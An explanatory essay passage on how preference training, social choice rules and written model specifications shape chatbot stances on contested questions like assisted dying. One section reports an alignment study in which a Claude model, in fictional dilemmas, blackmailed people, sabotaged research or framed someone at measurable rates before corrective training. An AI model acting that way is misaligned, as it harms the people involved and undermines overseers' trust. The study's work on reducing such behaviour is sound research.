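These other causes may also partly reflect people's values. Demonstrations can carry the judgments of an earlier model's raters, and pre-training text reflects what many people have written. But nobody selected those raters and writers as a sample of the public, so their influence doesn't make the stance a better measure of public values.

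The other factors can change a stance more easily when raters are more divided. In the rent-cap example, with a 55/45 split, adding a refusal to the comparisons turned a model that mostly argued for caps into one that nearly always gave the balanced answer. But if 95% of raters prefer one of two answers, training at λ = 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by about six trillion, which would outweigh almost any starting lean. The argument is therefore much weaker for questions on which almost everyone agrees.

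An outsider can't recover the raters' preferences from the finished model, but its developer sometimes can. With two possible answers, let q₀ be the first answer's probability before preference fine-tuning and q₁ its probability afterwards. If training reached its optimum, the share p of raters who preferred that answer satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\lambda\left(\log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1}-\log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\right)$$

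At λ = 0.1, a rise from 50% to 98% in how often a model gives an answer implies that about 60% of raters preferred that answer. If the model already gave it 98% of the time before preference fine-tuning and still does afterward, the implied split among raters is even. How far training moved a model is therefore better evidence about its raters than its final stance, although real training runs often stop short of the optimum these figures assume.

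Even a perfect record of which answers raters prefer would not show what policy they want the model to follow. Someone who supports assisted dying may still want a chatbot to set out both sides. Comparisons also hide how much people care. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences.

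Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can score one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first. This can happen because the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit can get a unanimous comparison wrong. The proof uses a simple linear reward model and shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

The argument succeeds for contested questions, and a decent opinion poll would be a far better guide to public values than a chatbot's stance. But the stance could still be a good one for a chatbot to have. A balanced default on assisted dying, for example, may be right even if it came about by accident, but the developer needs a better reason to defend it than that people preferred it.

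### Five targets for one question

In a hypothetical country, 50% of people would allow assisted dying only for the terminally ill, 15% would allow it for anyone with incurable and unbearable suffering, and 35% oppose it in every case. A user there asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal. The table compares five targets the developer could have chosen.

| Target | What the user gets | What the developer has to decide |
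|---|---|---|
| One best answer | The same answer as everyone else, perhaps a case for legalisation for the terminally ill | What makes an answer best, and for whom |
| The population's split | One of the three views, drawn at random in proportion to its support | Which population to match |
| The full range in one answer | All three views, with the reasons for each | Which views are reasonable enough to include |
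| The user's own view | An answer that fits what the user already believes | How to learn the user's view, and when to challenge it |
| Approval from all sides | The answer that most people on every side call fair | Who counts as a side |

If the chatbot gave each user one side, in proportion to public opinion, 35 users in 100 would get only the case against assisted dying, and they wouldn't know that other users got a different answer. Matching the user's view is reasonable when the user wants help writing a speech. As a default, it would mean repeating people's views back to them, and it wouldn't help someone who is undecided.

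*Overton pluralism*, which means presenting the full range of views in one answer, suits the undecided user better, and developers can train for it directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* starts from social situations, each with a list of reference views. The model first learns through SFT to list several views and then summarise them. GRPO then rewards each answer mainly for the share of reference views it covers, with up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for making the listed views distinct and 0.2 for format. Each listed view can match only one reference view, so the model can't earn credit twice for the same argument.

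Without the small reward for distinctness, the model padded its answers to raise its coverage, and they kept getting longer during training. But when the researchers gave distinctness as much weight as coverage, the coverage score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The trained version of Qwen3 8B scored 47.2 on the paper's main coverage test. The untrained version scored 27.3 when the prompt asked for several views, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with such a prompt. On an adapted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which starts from views that people wrote, the trained model scored 0.43, the untrained one 0.34 and GPT-5.4 0.44. The training helped on both tests, but the trained model outscored GPT-5.4 only on the first. One likely reason is that a language model wrote the reference views used in training and in the main test, so the trained model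 learned to cover the range of opinion that another model generated. People reviewed those views, but the paper acknowledges that the views may still favour the values of majority groups.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes letting the people who hold the views judge whether an answer is neutral. Under this proposal, an answer on a controversial topic should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, with the same percentage approving on every side. People approve of an answer if they think it fairly includes their perspective, whether or not they agree with it. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

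This target would prevent a narrow majority from making its own argument everyone's default. In the 55/45 rent-cap example, the pro answer wins when the three original answers are compared by preference, but few opponents of caps would call it fair. The invented figures below for assisted dying show that the details of the definition matter.

| Draft answer | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair |
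|---|---|---|
| Argues for legalisation | 90% | 15% |
| Sets out both cases, opening with patients' suffering | 80% | 65% |
| Remarks only that the question is complex | 40% | 40% |

If approval has to be exactly equal, the developer must pick the empty third answer, which both sides like less than the second. Stray also describes the procedure as choosing the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, and by that standard the second answer wins with 65%. This looser reading is better, but it gives a lot of power to the side that is hardest to please. If opponents of assisted dying rejected any answer that stated the other case well, their approval would be low for every good draft, and small differences in their approval would decide the choice. The result also depends on whether the 15% who favour wider access count as a separate side.

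Stray also rejects the goal of a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind. A developer who trained a model to have no effect on opinions would reward it for withholding good arguments. If a user opposed assisted dying because of a mistaken belief about the safeguards, this training would reward the model for leaving the mistake uncorrected. Unintended influence is still a real concern. In a 2024 experiment that Stray cites, talking about politics with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade.

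I expect a general chatbot to give similar answers on assisted dying whether its target is to present the full range of views or to win approval from all sides. The second target has the advantage that real people check the result.

### Whether preference training finds the best single answer

The case for a single answer is that a developer should do as much good as possible on average. If one answer to the question about assisted dying serves people better than any other, giving some users a worse one for the sake of variety is hard to justify. However, preference training may not find that answer.

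Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far training can miss it. They assume that each person i gets a benefit u_i(a), between 0 and 1, from answer a, and picks between two answers with some randomness:

$$P(i \text{ picks } a \text{ over } b)=\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(a)-u_i(b))\big)$$

The larger η is, the more reliably people pick the answer that benefits them more. At η = 5, someone who gets a benefit of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99% of the time. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could achieve to the average benefit of the model the method produces.

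Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while the remaining 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. At η = 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority's near-certain votes for it offset the majority's weak votes against it. The average benefit is 0.20 for A but only 0.08 for each of the others. If all the win rates are equal, no method can identify A from them. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

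$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at η = 5. RLHF without a KL penalty can do worse than this, but no worse than the square of the bound, or about 6.4.

Keeping the model close to its starting point can make RLHF much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in η. Suppose most people like answer C best and like A slightly, while a tiny minority loves B. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and one of the other two answers. If the minority is the right size, B wins slightly more of them than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. The starting model almost never gives C, and the limit on the KL divergence stops training from changing that. Training can still shift the model between A and B, so it moves the model to B, which benefits hardly anyone.

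*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, replies to the earlier paper and shares one of its authors, Haghtalab. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model gives. For RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards, it finds that distortion is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. Otherwise, distortion grows with the logarithm of the mismatch, which the paper describes as a moderate loss unless the mismatch is extreme.

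Developers can approximately meet this condition by having raters compare the starting model's own answers. Training a small Llama on UltraFeedback does not meet it, because the answers in that dataset come from several other models.

The reply is a good defence of RLHF for ordinary requests, but a weaker one for contested questions. The theorems concern the benefit that people's choices reveal. If users enjoy being told that they are right about assisted dying, a model with low distortion will be good at telling the average user that. An average also ignores how the benefit is spread. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a benefit of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but there is good reason to prefer the first on a question that divides a country.

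Gölz and colleagues find that a different method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, always achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. Rather than giving each answer a single score, it looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time on average against those of any other permitted model. In the 55/45 rent-cap example without a KL penalty, it would always give the pro answer, even if a refusal were added to the comparisons. This makes the result less arbitrary, but the model would still never give the answer that the 45% prefer. The method mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others, as when a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

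### Choosing a rule for disagreement

A developer who combines conflicting human judgments is already using a voting rule, even if nobody chose it. With an ordinary reward model, that rule is roughly the Borda count. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the rule openly, with help from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

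The choice matters because reasonable rules disagree. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The three voting rules pick different winners from the same rankings. The Borda count picks C, which few people rank last. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, because it has the fewest first choices, and then picks A by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority when majorities form a cycle, picks B. If A, B and C were answers about assisted dying, the developer's choice of rule would determine which one the model learned to give.

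One of their proposals is to have a jury rank the same set of answers, combine the rankings with an explicit rule, and train the reward model on the result. Another is to train a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer could then simulate a representative population and combine its ratings by any rule. Scoring each answer by the approval of the least satisfied side would give a trainable version of Stray's target. If the rule picks several winners, the developer could merge them into one response, as in Overton pluralism.

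Developers can also use social choice theory to identify faults they might otherwise overlook. Suppose 52% of a group prefers a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins a simple vote with 48%. The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, and language models produce many paraphrases. A stance could therefore gain or lose reward because of how many versions of each argument were in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to define what makes two answers close.

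Social choice theory doesn't determine which rule to use, and this is the main difficulty with the proposal. Its most famous result, Arrow's theorem, proves that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of attractive conditions at once. Conitzer and colleagues accept this and treat the choice of rule as one to make in public. Gölz and colleagues also use social choice, with average benefit as the criterion. The disagreement is over whether average benefit should settle a question such as assisted dying, and I don't think a theorem can decide that. An explicit rule at least lets people see what the developer decided and object to it.

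### Written rules

Developers can also write down how a model should behave and train it to follow the text. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the company's rules in October 2026, which now rest on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. On assisted dying, that favours helping users reach their own view. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. It will need careful application on contested questions, because a model could easily treat a remembered political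 preference as a reason to slant an explanation.

The earlier version had more specific rules for disputed subjects. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", both of which users could override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Contested questions include many difficult cases, and his main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in such cases.

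*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model, and describes itself as playing a crucial role in training. On political questions, it favours balanced information and discourages unsolicited opinions. Both companies have thus chosen to present something close to the full range of views in one answer by default, with one-sided help available on request.

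A written rule is easier to criticise than a reward model, because anyone can read it. But people disagree about principles as well as answers, and someone still has to decide what to do when two principles conflict.

In constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles, a language model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and its judgments train a reward model. The rest can be ordinary RLHF, so strong optimisation can amplify a slight bias in the judge's verdicts, as it does with human raters. If a principle asks for balanced answers, the judge's interpretation of "balanced" therefore matters at least as much as the principle's wording.

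Governments have begun to write their own rules. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing material such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on putting the principles into contracts.

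The order's neutrality principle concerns what developers intend, but much of the evidence on fine-tuning concerns unintended leans. Alpaca, for example, wasn't compiled to make models more supportive of immigration. A vendor could honestly deny building in any ideology and still sell a model with a clear lean, which only a test of its answers would reveal. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so it takes a position on a contested question while requiring neutrality.

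### Whether principles carry over to new questions

No list of rules can cover every contested question, so a written specification is useful only if the model applies it to topics it was not trained on. The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of fictional dilemmas in which a Claude model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

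Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples by the scores of Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set.

The researchers reached the same level with one twenty-eighth as much text by training on conversations in which the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The model trained this way also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, although the conversations looked much less like the test. Most of the improvement came from rewriting the advice to fit the constitution, since misbehaviour was 19% without that step. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail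 from 65% to 19%, and gains from the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that a developer who wants even-handed answers should teach the reasons for even-handedness and not just supply balanced essays. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't test political or moral disputes such as assisted dying. Nearly everyone condemns blackmail, so a model that has learned ordinary ethics has a clear answer. Being fair on assisted dying requires judging which views deserve space and how much, and people who agree on even-handedness disagree about that. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a model can learn a document's content without adopting it.

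Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was more pessimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training close to the test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey's remark is a reason not to assume that broader learning has happened, even though their successes show that it is possible.

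In the results on survey opinions, the leans that Liu, Xu and colleagues trained into models were weaker on new questions, and even-handedness might weaken in the same way. A developer could check by teaching a model the principle of even-handedness and the reasons for it with examples about abortion and gun control, and then asking people on every side of the assisted-dying debate whether the model's answers on that topic treat them fairly.
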